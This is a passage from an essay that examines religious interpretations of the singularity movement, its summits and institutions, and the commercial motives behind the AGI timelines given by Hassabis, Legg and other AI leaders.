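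Other critics look for the motive in religion. The science fiction writer Ken MacLeod had a character call the singularity "the Rapture for nerds" in 1998, and scholars have since made the comparison in detail. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that Moravec and Kurzweil repeat the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which believers feel alienated from a flawed world and expect to live in purified bodies in the perfect world that replaces it. In the modern version, the new world is digital and the new body is a machine or a program.

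In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the British philosopher John Gray described Victorian scholars who looked for messages from the dead, and Bolshevik "God-builders" who hoped that science would defeat death and preserved Lenin's body partly in that hope. Gray placed Kurzweil in the same tradition, as someone who uses science to escape death after science had made it harder to deny that people are animals and die.

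Kurzweil's thesis does resemble religious belief in that he expects a sudden transformation, the end of ageing and something like the return of his father. He replied in *The Singularity Is Near* that he had not been looking for a substitute for religion. He had begun to study technological trends to time his inventions, and his early career supports this account. Hope also doesn't explain why Vinge and Yudkowsky predicted much the same event and feared it, though religious apocalypses have always included terror as well.

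The main reply is that a belief's origin does not settle whether it is true. Johannes Kepler looked for a divine harmony in the planets' movements and found laws that astronomers still use. Anyone can check the price of computing without knowing why Kurzweil began to plot it. Motives matter only where the reader has to rely on the forecaster's judgement, as with the claims that a millionfold increase in computing power will make people a million times more intelligent, or that the result will be good. Sceptics can have motives too, such as a wish to believe that human minds are special.

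The religious reading is more useful for predicting how believers will behave. The American preacher William Miller taught that Christ would return by 1844. When he did not, some of Miller's followers left, but others decided that the date was right and that the event had taken place in heaven. If 2029 passes without human-level AI, a forecaster who reasons from evidence should explain what went wrong with the method. Geraci and Gray would have a stronger case if the forecaster instead decided that AGI had arrived on time in some sense nobody had noticed.

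### The summit and the university

The movement built institutions, though they look more like a conference business and a think tank than a church. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, initially to hasten the singularity by building a smarter-than-human machine. He soon concluded that such a machine would be dangerous by default, and the institute turned to studying how to make it safe.

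In 2006 the institute helped to organise the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. The investor Peter Thiel supported it, and Kurzweil was the main speaker. The summit then took place every year from 2007 to 2012. Sceptics also spoke, including the writers Douglas Hofstadter and Bill McKibben at the first summit and Brooks at the second.

Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008, and it opened the following year at a NASA research centre in California. It has never been an accredited university and has mainly offered short courses on fast-changing technologies, including expensive ones for executives, so its income depends on customers believing that change is accelerating. It took over the summit at the end of 2012, and the Singularity Institute then renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute now wants governments to stop the development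 of superintelligence, while the university teaches companies to profit from exponential technology.

The summit also influenced AI development by helping DeepMind find one of its first investors, Thiel. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded the company in 2010, both spoke at the summit that year and used the occasion to meet him.

### Dates from people who sell AI

Hassabis and Legg now give some of the earliest AGI dates of any prominent researchers. In October 2026 The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI that knew only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In November the news site Digg reported that Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before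 2028 at 65 per cent. He means a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, which is a less demanding standard because most people could not have discovered general relativity. The two founders may therefore agree about the technology while giving different dates.

Both men have a commercial interest in being believed. AI companies must raise enormous sums for data centres years before customers pay for them, and an early date for AGI makes the investment look more attractive. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes *The Economist* as saying that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". An October 2025 agreement also tied OpenAI's payments to AGI, requiring it to share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI.

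Driverless cars show how badly such forecasts can turn out. Brooks collected twenty predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of them should have come true by the end of 2025, and by his strict standard none had. But Brooks has a stake too, because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and gains if customers share his doubts about humanoid ones.

Legg's record makes marketing a less likely explanation in his case. At the end of 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old and had nothing to sell, he wrote on his blog that his estimate for human-level AI was centred on 2028. He has said that he formed this view in about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His date has barely moved in 25 years, so he did not invent it to sell the latest model. But Kurzweil's book partly inspired Legg's forecast, so the forecast does not independently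 confirm Kurzweil's.

A simple sales motive also does not explain why some of these leaders want to slow down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, with support from Hassabis, Altman and Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Companies do not usually ask governments to take the power to block their products. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, offered an explanation that fits a commercial motive, calling Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

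How much a developer loses by the delay is better evidence of its sincerity than the speeches are. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, partly because smaller-scale research continues. A developer that paused for a year while competitors carried on would lose far more, and its pause would be much harder to explain as marketing.
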